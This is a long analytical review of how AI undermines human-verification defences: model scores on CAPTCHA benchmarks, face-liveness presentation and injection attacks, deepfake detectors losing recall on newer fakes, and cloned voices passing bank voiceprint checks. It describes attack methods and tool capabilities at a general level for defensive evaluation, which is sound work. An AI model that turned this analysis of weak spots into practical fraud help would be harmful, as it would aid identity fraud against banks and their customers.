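The scores in the table come from a medium setting for how long the model reasons, where the developer offers one. Ding and colleagues chose that setting because people need only about half a minute per puzzle. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2%, though it was tested on one version of each puzzle instead of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4% at its highest. An attacker willing to pay and wait can therefore do considerably better than the scores in the table. The figure for people comes from three of the paper's own authors, none of whom had built or reviewed the puzzles, and members of the public would probably do somewhat worse.

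The new results also cast doubt on how long Liu and colleagues' 27 puzzle families will stay hard for AI models. GPT-5.2 solved one of their five cube-folding puzzles and none of the five about recognising an object from another viewpoint. On the new benchmark's folding, rotation and viewpoint puzzles, GPT-6 Astra solved 85.3%, against 92% for people. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the puzzles are different and Ding and colleagues did not select theirs for being hard for a particular model. Only a retest of the 27 families would settle the question.

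GPT-6 Astra's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times with different details, and the model got all three right on 58.4% of tasks. If its errors had been random, that figure would have been about 41%. People's errors looked much closer to random. They got all three right on 84.8% of tasks, compared with the roughly 83% expected by chance. A defender who knows which tasks a model keeps failing can use more of them.

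### Replacing puzzles as models improve

CAPTCHA suppliers say they already do this. In a February post on its own site, hCaptcha (2026) wrote that it runs many kinds of challenge at once and discards or changes any that programs start solving more often. The company accepts that models have improved at recognising images, but expects differences between machine and human perception to stay useful for years.

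As evidence, hCaptcha cites drops of 70–90% in attack volume on sites that installed its premium service. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the puzzles, because the service also includes invisible checks on visitors and some attackers may have moved to easier targets. The post gives no figures for how often current models solve hCaptcha's current puzzles. The company says it had already detected criminal fraud and abuse campaigns in 2026 that were probably using a commercial AI browser. That is early for criminal use of agents, but the company doesn't say whether the agents were solving CAPTCHAs.

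Wang and colleagues advise operators to test their puzzles regularly against new models and be ready to replace them. Independent results support this policy in principle. Models soon solved two of the puzzle types they recommended, which suggests that operators should test every few months. With a yearly review, those two types could have stayed in service for most of a year after a model that could solve them came out.

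Replacing puzzles is harder than it used to be, however. When each solver handled one type of puzzle, almost any change would stop it. Against a general model, a change helps only if the model does badly on the new puzzle, and someone has to find such a puzzle first. Generating puzzles automatically doesn't solve that problem. Liu and colleagues' system can produce endless new jigsaws, which prevents an attacker from reusing old answers, but a model that has become good at jigsaws will solve the new ones too.

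Puzzles must also be quick and easy for nearly everyone, including people who are old, tired or unfamiliar with computers. Human ability does not improve from year to year, and the number of such tasks that models fail has been shrinking. Suppliers with large research teams may keep finding suitable tasks for some time, but a website that never updates its puzzle will not benefit.

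## Face liveness checks in remote identity verification

Photos of most people's faces are easy to find, so a selfie that matches a passport does not prove that the passport holder took it. Banks that open accounts by phone therefore often add a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. Customers don't have to solve anything, so human ability doesn't limit these checks as it limits CAPTCHAs. But like CAPTCHAs, they rely on a task that machines used to do badly, in this case producing a face that moves and reflects light like a real one.

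An active check gives the customer an instruction, such as turning the head, and tests whether the right movement comes at the right time. A passive check gives no instruction and analyses a selfie or short video for finer details that suggest a real face, such as the difference between skin and a screen. Active checks require more effort from the customer. They work well against a printed photo, and against a recorded video if the instructions vary unpredictably. They work less well once a generator can animate another person's face to match the attacker's movements as they happen.

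### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

Good liveness checks are now hard to fool with a presentation attack, such as a photo or mask shown to the camera. Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, told members of the European Association for Biometrics that the best systems easily recognise a screen held up to the camera. This gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera, according to Biometric Update.

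An injection attack bypasses the physical camera, so there is no screen in front of the lens for the software to detect. EAB experts also warn that injection attacks are much easier to repeat in bulk, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Presentation attacks usually take manual work each time.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for testing defenses against injection, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which distinguishes the false material from the method of getting it into the system. A defense can target either. Software that judges whether a video looks synthetic targets the material, so it faces the same ageing problem as other deepfake detectors. Software that checks whether the video came from a real camera targets the method. More lifelike video does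 not weaken that check, although attackers can also improve their injection methods. A liveness product may contain both kinds of software, which can age at different speeds.

Certification has mostly covered presentation attacks. A laboratory holds photos, screens and masks up to the camera and counts how many get through. The usual benchmark is ISO/IEC 30107-3, according to the trade site ID Tech Wire. A product can pass such a test without being tested on injected video. Its presentation-attack software may still catch some injected fakes, and ISO's draft standard on injection attacks accepts such software as a possible defense, but the certificate doesn't show how many it catches. The draft standard's own tests leave out presentation attacks, so a bank worried about both kinds of attack needs evidence from two tests.

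### The wait for an injection test

ISO published the first edition of its presentation-attack test in 2017. According to Biometric Update, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and the EAB were examining injection attacks by 2021, well before most of the industry understood the problem. In May 2022 Sensity told The Verge that nine of the ten liveness products it had tested were extremely vulnerable to deepfakes. Sensity did not name the products publicly, and it had a commercial interest in the result because it sells deepfake detection.

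Europe got a common test on 26 November 2024, when the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. The international version is taking longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | ISO publishes a test standard for presentation attacks |
| 2021 | German agency and EAB examine injection attacks |
| May 2022 | Sensity reports weaknesses in nine of ten products |
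| October 2024 | ISO members receive a French proposal for an international injection standard |
| November 2024 | CEN publishes the European specification |
| December 2024 | ISO members vote to start work |
| April 2025 | ISO circulates a first working draft |
| June 2026 | ISO still lists the standard as a working draft |

The European test came 30 months after Sensity's announcement and roughly three to four years after the work in Germany. The international standard was still unpublished in June 2026, more than four years after Sensity's announcement. ISO's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) records the French proposal, and ISO (2025) records the first draft. A working draft normally still has to go through committee, enquiry and approval stages. *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, a Biometric Update post sponsored by a testing laboratory, gives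 2027 as the planned publication year, which would make the gap about five years.

These intervals measure how long buyers had no common test for injection defenses. Vendors could already sell such defenses before 2024, but a bank had no standard way to compare them. According to Biometric Update, the French company Unissey was the first to confirm that its product met the European specification, in late 2024. The specification had been published only weeks earlier, so Unissey had probably prepared using drafts. Agreeing on the test seems to have taken longer than at least one vendor needed to build a product that could pass it.

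The time to first break is harder to establish, because neither the German work nor Sensity's announcement gives the release date of a capable model. FinCEN saw deepfake reports increase starting in 2023, at least a year before the European test existed. Those reports cover several kinds of fraud, so it is unclear how many involved a liveness check.

Regulation has started to catch up. A European standard for remote identity checks now requires testing and documented evidence of injection detection, according to Biometric Update. ISO has also approved a project on testing whether biometric systems can detect deepfakes, described in *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, but it is at an even earlier stage. Cameras could in principle add cryptographic proof that their footage is genuine, but EAB experts do not expect this to become mandatory soon.

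### What attackers' tools could do by early 2025

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the tools. It covers 17 face-swapping programs and eight camera-injection programs discussed on criminal forums, messaging channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

| Capability | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Swaps faces in real time | 5 of 17 |
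| Swaps faces in real time and can feed the result into a live check | 3 of 17 |
| Preserves subtle expressions in moving video | 6 of 17 |
| Copes better with poor lighting | 2 of 17 |
| Injects a live stream as well as recorded video | 3 of 8 |

Most of the face-swapping programs were made for entertainment or creative work. Three of the injection programs were free and the others cost about $10 to $3,000, so price would not keep many fraudsters out.

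The injection programs' main weakness was timing. Most struggled to keep up with unpredictable instructions, and the researchers concluded that most seemed unable to defeat modern verification systems reliably. This favors active checks, but their strength depends partly on attackers' software being slow, and faster hardware and smaller models will erode that advantage. The report, published in January 2026, forecasts more realistic face swaps and more injection attacks over the following 12 to 15 months.

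The evidence is weaker than the report's summary suggests. The summary warns that some tools can already impersonate people convincingly enough to undermine banks' identity checks, but the researchers did not test the 17 face-swapping programs. Their findings on these programs come entirely from the programs' own websites and documentation. Developers may exaggerate what their software can do, and the makers of an entertainment app have no reason to mention how it performs against those checks. The World Economic Forum also did not test the injection programs against every commercial product, and it acknowledges that its sample may not be representative.

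By December 2026, even the most recently collected tools in the sample were at least 19 months old, so the table is better evidence of what criminals could get in early 2025 than of what they can get now. Repeating the same review every year, with real tests, would directly measure how quickly liveness checks are becoming less effective.

### Attempts, successes and missing denominators

Field data shows that criminals try injection attacks in large numbers. The security company Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to get past one financial institution's liveness checks between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. The attackers used AI-generated material to apply for loans.

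The figure counts attempts, not fraudulent loans, and one persistent attacker could account for many of them. It also omits undetected attacks, which a bank most needs to know about. Judging how common the attacks were would require the total number of applications. Injection attempts made up about 8% of applications if the institution received 100,000 in those eight months, but less than 0.1% if it received ten million.

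In an earlier case, Group-IB helped an Indonesian institution identify more than 1,100 deepfake attempts, also on loan applications. The two totals may come from different institutions and periods, so they are not evidence of growth.

The share of enrolment attempts that are fake would be more useful than the number of fake attempts. Lim (2025), in *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes*, reported that more than 70% of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake. These are presumably the worst-hit firms, so the figure is a poor guide to a typical bank. Suppose a liveness check stops 99% of fakes and accepts every real customer. If 1% of applicants are fake, about one in 9,900 of the accounts the bank opens will be fraudulent. If 70% are fake, about one in 44 will be. A rise in the share of fake applicants can therefore leave a bank with many more fraudulent accounts even if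 its liveness check has not become less accurate.

Companies that sell identity checks publish more dramatic numbers:

| Company | Claimed increase |
|---|---|
| Signicat | Deepfake fraud attempts up 2,137% in three years |
| iProov | Injection attacks up 783% in 2024 |
| iProov | Injection attacks on iPhones and other iOS devices up 741% in 2025 |
| Jumio | Injection attacks up 88% in 2025 |
| Entrust | Injection attacks up 40% in a year |

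The World Economic Forum reports the 783% and 88% figures secondhand. The others come from BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent*, iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) and Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025).

All of these companies benefit if banks believe that attacks are soaring. They also give percentages without a starting number, so a rise of 783% could mean 88 attacks instead of 10, or 88,300 instead of 10,000. A company will record more attacks if it gains customers or improves its detection, even if criminals are no more active. Signicat's figure draws on a survey of 1,200 people in finance and payments, so it may partly reflect growing awareness of deepfakes. The estimates vary too widely to use any of them as a measure of how fast the threat is growing.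 They all show attempts increasing, which fits with the availability of cheap tools.

Even an accurate count of attacks on account opening would miss later fraud. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, which uses data up to August 2026, found more fraud against existing accounts than against new ones in banking, payments and professional services. A drop in attacks on liveness checks at sign-up might therefore mean only that criminals have moved elsewhere.

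### The ABN AMRO case

For the ABN AMRO fraud, by contrast, the number of successes is known but the number of attempts is not. Prosecutors counted 46 accounts at a hearing in March 2026. Reports of the judgment on 17 June, which Drimble carried from the Dutch national broadcaster NOS, put the number at 47. The reports do not explain the difference, but both figures come from coverage of the court proceedings, so the scale of the fraud is well established.

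The court was due to give judgment on 31 March but ordered further investigation instead, according to iProov (2026). Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation for the bank. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reported that the court eventually awarded the bank just over €13,000, which is roughly €280 per account. The award does not include whatever people lost to the scammers who used the accounts.

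The man said in his defense that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had created the images by controlling his computer remotely. But DutchNews.nl reports that several of the photos and documents were on his phone, and that he had transferred money to some of the accounts. iProov adds that border police found debit cards for several ABN AMRO accounts in his car.

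It is less clear whether the case shows a liveness check failing. DutchNews.nl describes a system that compared an identity document with a selfie. According to iProov, the deepfake blended a woman's eyes and mouth into the man's face, which would help fool a face match. Neither account establishes whether ABN AMRO also tested for liveness, or whether the man showed the images to a camera or injected them. The case shows that deepfakes got through a major bank's selfie check dozens of times over several months, but it cannot be used to calculate a liveness check's failure rate.

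ABN AMRO had been accepting selfies at sign-up for about nine years when the man began opening accounts in 2025. The bank may have changed the software several times in that period, so the test itself may be newer than the sign-up procedure.

### Zero passes in 600 attempts

Laboratory results look much better for defenders. In May 2026 the biometrics company Aware announced that none of 600 injection attempts got past its liveness software in a test by the laboratory BixeLab. The test used ten kinds of fake material and four attack methods, and followed the European specification CEN/TS 18099, according to ID Tech Wire's *Aware reports zero injection attack bypasses in BixeLab CEN/TS 18099 evaluation* (2026).

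Even if all 600 attempts fail, the true pass rate could be above zero, with an upper bound of about 0.5% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of succeeding. The probability of seeing no successes is then (1 − *p*)^600, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.5% and is lower still for higher values of *p*.

An upper bound of 0.5% is a strong result, but it can still allow a lot of fraud. At that rate, 8,065 attempts like those Group-IB recorded would produce about 40 successes. This only illustrates scale, because the product and attacks in the test differed from those in Group-IB's record, and the true rate could be far lower.

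The bound also applies only to the mix of attacks that BixeLab used. A criminal who finds one weak spot will keep using it, so the pass rate for the best attack matters more than the average. There is much less evidence about any single kind of attack. If BixeLab divided its attempts evenly, the bounds would be:

| Group of attempts | Attempts | Upper bound on pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks together | 600 | 0.5% |
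| One attack method | 150 | 2% |
| One kind of false material | 60 | 5% |
| One kind of material with one method | 15 | 18% |

Even these figures assume that repeated attempts are independent. Software that blocks a fake once will probably block a near-identical one again, so 15 repeats may provide little more information than one. More attempts also cannot set a bound for an attack that the laboratory did not include.

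BixeLab tested three versions of Oz Forensics' software between May and August 2025, and all three blocked every injection attempt without rejecting any genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*.

Ingenium, a different laboratory, spent 40 days looking for an injection attack that worked against iProov's product and found none, according to SecurityBrief. This is closer to how a determined criminal behaves than testing a fixed list of attacks, although criminals can keep trying for longer than 40 days. iProov reports in *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* that the product rejected 1.3% of genuine users in the test. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 honest applicants would turn away about 1,300 of them, at least at the first attempt.

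The published results probably also make the market look better than it is. The vendors in these cases announced their own successes, while a vendor whose product failed would have little reason to announce it and could fix the problem and retake the test. The results are good evidence that some products can stop the injection attacks laboratories were using in 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence that the product installed at any particular bank can.

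Government tests avoid some of this selection, because an agency can test many products under the same conditions and publish the failures too. In 2023 NIST published an evaluation of 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of presentation attack. Some algorithms did well on particular types, but none caught all nine. The US Department of Homeland Security began testing remote identity products that year, and its liveness tests also used presentation attacks. Neither evaluation measured resistance to injection, so the clean results against it still come mainly from tests that vendors chose to publicise.

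Standards bodies also have to decide how to keep an injection test current. The EAB is discussing a minimum list of attack methods that every laboratory would recognise, and says the ISO standard will probably weight attacks by complexity. A shared list would make products easier to compare, but vendors could design their products around it, and attackers could use other methods. If ISO publishes in 2027 as planned, the standard will have taken between two and a little over three years from proposal to publication. Laboratories would need to update the attacks they use much more often than that.

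## Deepfake detectors tested on newer fakes

Some liveness products include a detector that judges whether a video looks synthetic, and journalists and content moderators can use the same kind of detector on pictures posted online. The ageing of these detectors is easier to measure than that of CAPTCHAs or whole liveness checks, because researchers can train a detector on the fakes available at one date, leave it unchanged, and count how many later fakes it catches.

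### One detector, two sets of fakes

Richings and colleagues tested detectors on newer fakes in November 2025, using DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2024) describes people talking and gesturing in front of their own webcams, which is fairly close to what a bank sees in a remote identity check. The first version came out in August 2024, and the fakes in version 2.0 date from April 2025. Each version contains about 200 people, and nobody appears in both test sets.

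The detector first runs a neural network on up to 50 still frames per video, cropped to the face. A second network then checks the results in order for inconsistencies over time. Most of the useful evidence was in the still frames. When the detector also had to identify the type of fake, adding the second network raised its accuracy only from 91.1% to 94.1%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fakes caught | Genuine videos flagged | AUROC |
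|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 2024 version | 98.7% | 2.7% | 99.7% |
| 2025 version | 2025 version | 99.2% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| 2024 version | 2025 version | 64.2% | 4.2% | 90.2% |
| 2025 version | 2024 version | 97.8% | 24.2% | 94.5% |

The detector trained on the 2024 version missed about 1 in 100 fakes from its own generation and 36 in 100 from the next. The same design caught 99.2% of the newer fakes after training on similar ones, so they were still detectable.

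The paper's precision figures imply about five fakes for every genuine video in the newer test set, but its breakdown of the dataset lists more genuine videos than fakes. The ratio of fakes to genuine videos affects the 69.5% overall accuracy the paper reports for the outdated detector but not the percentages in the table, so recall is safer to quote than accuracy.

Barrington and colleagues report in the 2026 conference version of *The DeepSpeak Dataset* that leading detectors also failed on the dataset unless they were retrained.

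### Six months, eight months or several years

Richings and colleagues attribute the drop to generation techniques "from just six months later", but the two datasets are eight months apart (August 2024 and April 2025). The programs that made the fakes have a different age gap.

More than half of the fakes in the older test set are lip-sync videos, in which software changes only the mouth. Programs published in 2020 and 2022 produced these videos, and programs from 2024 produced the lip-sync videos in the newer set. The newer lip-sync fakes therefore reflect two to four more years of progress.

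Judging by publication dates, about 47% of the fakes in the newer set came from programs that were already public when the first DeepSpeak version appeared. Some of the fakes that the detector missed may therefore have come from old tools that were not in its training data.

The mix of techniques changed too. Avatars (animated photos) make up 51% of the newer test fakes and none of the older ones. The study does not report the outdated detector's recall by technique, but if the detector missed only avatars, it missed about 70% of them.

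The last row of the table gives another reason for caution, because it includes errors that better generators cannot explain. A detector trained in 2025 should not be out of date for videos from 2024, and it caught nearly all of the older fakes, but it also flagged 24% of the genuine videos. No generator made those videos, so something else about the older collection must have caused these errors.

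AUROC fell by 9.5 points when the older detector was tested on newer videos, and by 5.3 points when the newer detector was tested on older ones. If the 5.3-point drop comes only from testing on an unfamiliar dataset, then unfamiliarity accounts for more than half of the loss that looks like ageing. This estimate is rough, since the two datasets may not be equally unfamiliar to each other's detectors. Richings and colleagues attribute the larger drop to better and more varied fakes in version 2.0, which is plausible. Still, the fall from 98.7% to 64.2% probably overstates the effect of eight months of generator progress alone.

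### Images posted on X, 2023 to 2025

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used fakes that had circulated on the social network X. They drew on Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts. Their test set contained 10,866 images posted from 2023 to 2025 that they had classified as AI-generated, and an equal number of genuine images posted with misleading captions.

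The researchers tested six models without retraining any of them. Three were specialised detectors called SPAI, RINE and BFree. For the rest, they asked the general-purpose models Gemma 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini whether each picture was AI-made or real.

Between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025, RINE's recall fell from 74.7% to 39.3% and BFree's from 70.7% to 41.7%. False positive rates stayed roughly stable, so the drop was not just a result of the detectors flagging fewer images overall. But those rates were high throughout, averaging 30.5% for RINE and 27.8% for BFree. By late 2025, RINE was flagging 39% of fakes and about 31% of genuine images. Its accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

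The general-purpose models' scores fell less, with Gemma 3 dropping from 82.2% to 62.2% and Grok from 61.1% to 45.7%. These models may rely more on what a picture shows and less on faint traces the generator left. For instance, all three specialised detectors missed a fake picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, while the general models caught it, perhaps because the scene was unlikely. That kind of clue doesn't help with a fake passport photo, where nothing about the scene is odd.

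The labels are imperfect. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned them by combining keywords in the users' notes with Gemma 3's judgement, and a manual check of a sample confirmed 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images. Gemma 3 was then tested against labels it had helped assign, which may have inflated its score. The dataset also includes only fakes that somebody noticed, and detectors might do worse on fakes that fooled everyone.

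The dates in this study are those of the images, so it measures how much harder fakes became for a fixed piece of software to detect. It does not show detectors declining after their release, since RINE appeared at a conference in 2024 and BFree at one in 2025, while the images date back to early 2023. Someone who adopted BFree in the second half of 2025 would have started at about 42%.

### Turning the falls into half-lives

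A half-life puts falls over different periods on one scale. It assumes that recall shrinks by the same proportion every month. If recall goes from *R*₀ to *R*₁ in *t* months, then:

half-life = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*R*₀ ÷ *R*₁)

For the Turing Institute's detector, assuming eight months between the datasets, the result is 8 × 0.693 ÷ 0.430, or about 13 months. For the images on X, the midpoints of the first and last half-years are 30 months apart.

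| Detector | Recall at start | Recall at end | Months | Half-life of recall | Half-life of recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute | 98.7% | 64.2% | 8 | 13 months | 12 months |
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30 | 32 months | 13 months |
| BFree | 70.7% | 41.7% | 30 | 39 months | 18 months |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 30 | 71 months | 43 months |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% | 30 | 75 months | 42 months |

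Judged on recall alone, the specialised detectors on X seem to have lasted two to three times as long as the Turing Institute's. This is partly because Richings and colleagues replaced all the fakes in the test at once with fakes from unfamiliar programs. People on X presumably kept posting pictures from older generators alongside the new ones, so the mix there changed gradually.

A larger part comes from the formula, which lets recall decay towards zero. RINE flags about three in ten genuine images as fake, so even if it lost all ability to tell fakes from genuine images, it would still flag about three in ten fakes. Its recall therefore can't fall much below about 30%, and as it gets close, the decline slows and the half-life looks longer.

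The last column removes this effect by subtracting the false positive rate from recall before calculating the half-life, which leaves only the part of recall that comes from telling fakes from real media. (For the images on X, the calculation uses each detector's average false positive rate over the three years.) RINE's half-life then falls to 13 months, compared with 12 for the Turing Institute's detector. The close match is probably partly luck, because one study used face videos and the other used all kinds of pictures. But after the correction, the two studies seem to disagree much less than their headline numbers do.

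Each of these figures comes from only two points, too few to show the shape of the curve, so none should be treated as a constant. The Turing Institute figure also depends heavily on the assumed age difference between the generators. It would be 10 months if the difference were six months, and 39 months if it were two years. A different alarm threshold would change all of the figures.

### Sudden drops when the technology changes

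It is also doubtful that detector performance declines smoothly. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained and tested detectors on 14 generators in order of release. Performance fell significantly when a generator had a substantially new design. In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 36 image generators released between March 2017 and August 2024, sorted by date into nine groups of four. At each step, they trained a detector on every group so far and then tested it on the next, which covered about ten months of releases on average.

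Detector performance dropped most on the group of generators that included the first Stable Diffusion models, from August 2022. It dropped less on several forerunners released in late 2021. Many earlier generators were GANs, which are trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so it leaves different traces. Once detectors had been trained on a few diffusion models, they handled later ones better.

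Apart from these jumps, training on older generators carried over fairly well to newer ones. The best baseline detector averaged an AUROC of 94.2% on generators absent from its training data, but its accuracy was 84.1%, so it still misclassified about one image in six at the threshold it used. A follow-up paper, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025), raised the best AUROC to 97.4%, mainly by training for longer and on images compressed several times, as happens on social networks. Both papers have two authors from the detection company IdentifAI.

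In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) reach the much bleaker conclusion that detectors fall to random guessing within three dataset releases. They trained small detectors, light enough for a smartphone, on six datasets in order of release from 2018 to 2024, trying more than 600 combinations of methods and settings. The releases were unevenly spaced, with a first gap of 27 months and two other datasets released in the same year.

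The decline is small because even on the very next dataset, the best AUROC that any combination achieved was 59.4%, and guessing would score 50%. Fontana and colleagues calculated their final figure of 51.5% rather than observing it. They took the 59.4% and shrank its lead over guessing three times, each time by the average rate of decline across their experiments.

Their datasets also differ in more than age. The earliest holds 620 small face-swap videos, while the last two consist of images that Stable Diffusion generated from scratch. A detector trained to spot swapped faces is poorly prepared to judge a wholly artificial image of something else. AI-GenBench is a better guide to how well a detector handles the next generator of a familiar kind. The six-dataset experiment is closer to the worst case, in which the type of fake changes completely.

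More recent evidence suggests that detectors go stale more slowly, at least for still images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, published in November 2026, compares five methods on 33 generators. Its new method, FOX, has an average AUROC of 96.1% across all 33 and 93.4% on the 14 released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. Those averages imply about 98% on the 19 older generators, nearly five points higher than on the newer ones.

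The same comparison includes RINE and a version of BFree, both retrained on the collection used for all five methods. RINE's AUROC fell from about 87% on the 19 older generators to 83.7% on the 14 newest, and BFree's fell from about 94% to 88.8%. These drops look small compared with the two detectors' losses on X, but the tests are very different, and AUROC can stay high even when recall collapses.

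### What retraining requires

The main work in retraining is collecting examples. Richings and colleagues needed videos of about 100 people for the best results, which amounts to several thousand clips because DeepSpeak has dozens of videos of each person.

A bank is unlikely to get that from the frauds it catches. For example, the dozens of successful fakes in the ABN AMRO case all used the same man's face. Richings and colleagues did not test whether a smaller but deliberately varied group of people would be enough.

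Computing power is a lesser obstacle. In the follow-up to AI-GenBench, Pellegrini and colleagues compared ways of updating a detector whenever four new generators appeared:

- Retraining on everything collected so far worked best, but the work grows with every update.
- Training on the new fakes plus a shrinking sample of old ones cost 43% as much on average. AUROC on the next, unseen generators was only 0.9 points lower.
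- Training on the new fakes alone cost 23% as much, but the detectors forgot older generators. One model's AUROC on those fell to 82.1%, against 92.0% with full retraining.

Forgetting matters for fraud, because criminals can go on using an old program for as long as it works.

Fontana and colleagues report an even larger reduction in computing time, with updates taking about 155 times less than full retraining. Their best updated detector reached an AUROC of 93.2% across the six datasets, compared with 96.0% for the same model retrained in full. But none of the updating methods they tested made detectors noticeably better at recognising fakes in later datasets they had not yet been trained on.

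Studies differ on whether it is better to update an old detector or train a new one. Richings and colleagues got better results from new detectors when they had enough data, while Pellegrini and colleagues got better results from updating. Their best model reached an AUROC of 94.6% on unseen generators when updated from the previous version, compared with 91.2% when trained anew. However, the updated detectors had also gone through more rounds of training in total, and the same paper shows that extra training helps, so their advantage may have little to do with what they retained from earlier training.

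### A detector with regular updates

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, July 2026) evaluates a system designed to stay current. Miyachi and Uys both work for BitMind, which makes the system, so they had an interest in showing that updates help. BitMind runs an open competition in which some participants earn money by generating fakes that fool the current detectors, and others by submitting better detectors. The company develops the winning entries into its own product.

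Miyachi and Uys tested three dated versions of the image detector and three of the video detector on fixed sets of fakes from recent generators. The November 2025 versions had not been trained on any of those generators.

| Version | AUROC on images | AUROC on videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| January 2026 | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| April 2026 | 90.2% | 93.6% |

Miyachi and Uys acknowledge that the later versions had trained on other output from the same families of generators. The table therefore measures how much performance a detector recovers by training on known generators, and is little guide to how it will do on unknown ones. The versions may also differ in design, so newer training data may not account for all of the improvement.

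A second test is closer to what a customer would experience. Miyachi and Uys froze the April versions and ran them on fakes that competitors produced between late June and 8 July 2026, more than two months later. The image detector caught 92.3% and the video detector 80.0%, with little change from week to week. There is no matching figure for April, so the test can't show whether recall had dropped since then. The test also included no genuine images or videos, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

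The updated April version still did worse on an unfamiliar design. On a separate collection of 21 image generators, it scored at least 99.9% on 18 but only 85.6% on one called Hourglass. Most modern generators work on a compressed version of a picture and expand it at the end, while Hourglass builds the picture directly. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces left by the expansion step, but they have not yet tested this.

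The April 2026 version of BitMind's detector caught 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos at a strict threshold, where it wrongly flags only 1% of genuine items. The fakes had circulated on social media in 2024, so they were already old when BitMind exported that version.

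## Cloned voices and banks

Banks rely on voices in two ways. On customer phone lines, software compares a caller's speech with a voiceprint, a stored numerical description of the customer's voice. In payment departments, employees act on instructions partly because they recognise the voice of the person giving them. Voice cloning, which generates speech that sounds like a particular person, threatens both. Journalists have fooled voiceprint checks with cloned voices in tests, and thieves have used cloned voices to trick people, in some cases stealing tens of millions.

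### Voiceprints before cheap cloning

A customer enrols by speaking to the bank's phone system, which measures features of the speech and stores the result. On later calls, the software scores how closely the caller matches and accepts anyone above a threshold. Lloyds Bank told its British customers that Voice ID analysed over 100 characteristics, including accent and speed, and would recognise them even with a cold, according to gHacks' *Watch how AI is after your bank account now*. The software has to tolerate some variation because nobody sounds exactly the same every day, so an impostor doesn't need a perfect copy.

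Fortune (2025) reported that voiceprints became popular for wealthy clients more than a decade ago. Barclays introduced them for wealth-management clients in 2013, and HSBC offered them to ordinary British customers from 2016. Many banks used the slogan "Your voice is your password", according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. Banks adopted voiceprints partly to shorten calls. Voiceprints also help customers who have trouble with passwords or apps (Shearman, 2026, *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*), which gives banks a reason to keep them.

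An impersonator could sometimes get past a voiceprint check without AI. In May 2017 the BBC reported that the non-identical twin of one of its journalists had got into the journalist's HSBC account by imitating his voice. The practical risk was small because few customers have a twin who would steal from them, but voice cloning extends it to anyone whose voice has been recorded.

### The Lloyds test

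In late January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a cheap voice-cloning service to the public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 485* gives 22 February as the date the reporter Joseph Cox used audio from that service to pass Lloyds's Voice ID check and get into his own account. This first break came about a month after the service opened.

Cox wrote that he could see his balances and transactions, but he did not show that he could move money. He was also copying his own voice to enter his own account, so a thief would have faced extra obstacles. One success is not enough to tell how often the method works. But American Banker notes that The Wall Street Journal also got past a bank's voice check with a cloned voice in 2023, so the problem was not limited to Lloyds.

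The one-month figure depends on counting from January 2023. Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, demonstrated imitations of politicians' voices in April 2017, and counting from then gives almost six years. The later date is better for judging what an ordinary criminal could do, because by then cloning was cheap and took little skill. Researchers had been testing synthetic speech against voice-recognition software for years before 2023, and Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the consultancy Datos Insights, told American Banker, "We've known for a long time that voice ID is spoofable."

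### Three years later

According to gHacks, Lloyds responded to the test by pointing out that Voice ID was optional. The bank also argued that a voiceprint was safer than questions about personal information, and that other layers of security backed it up.

On 22 July 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions would still accept a voiceprint as authority to move a lot of money. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had itself held back a voice-cloning model.

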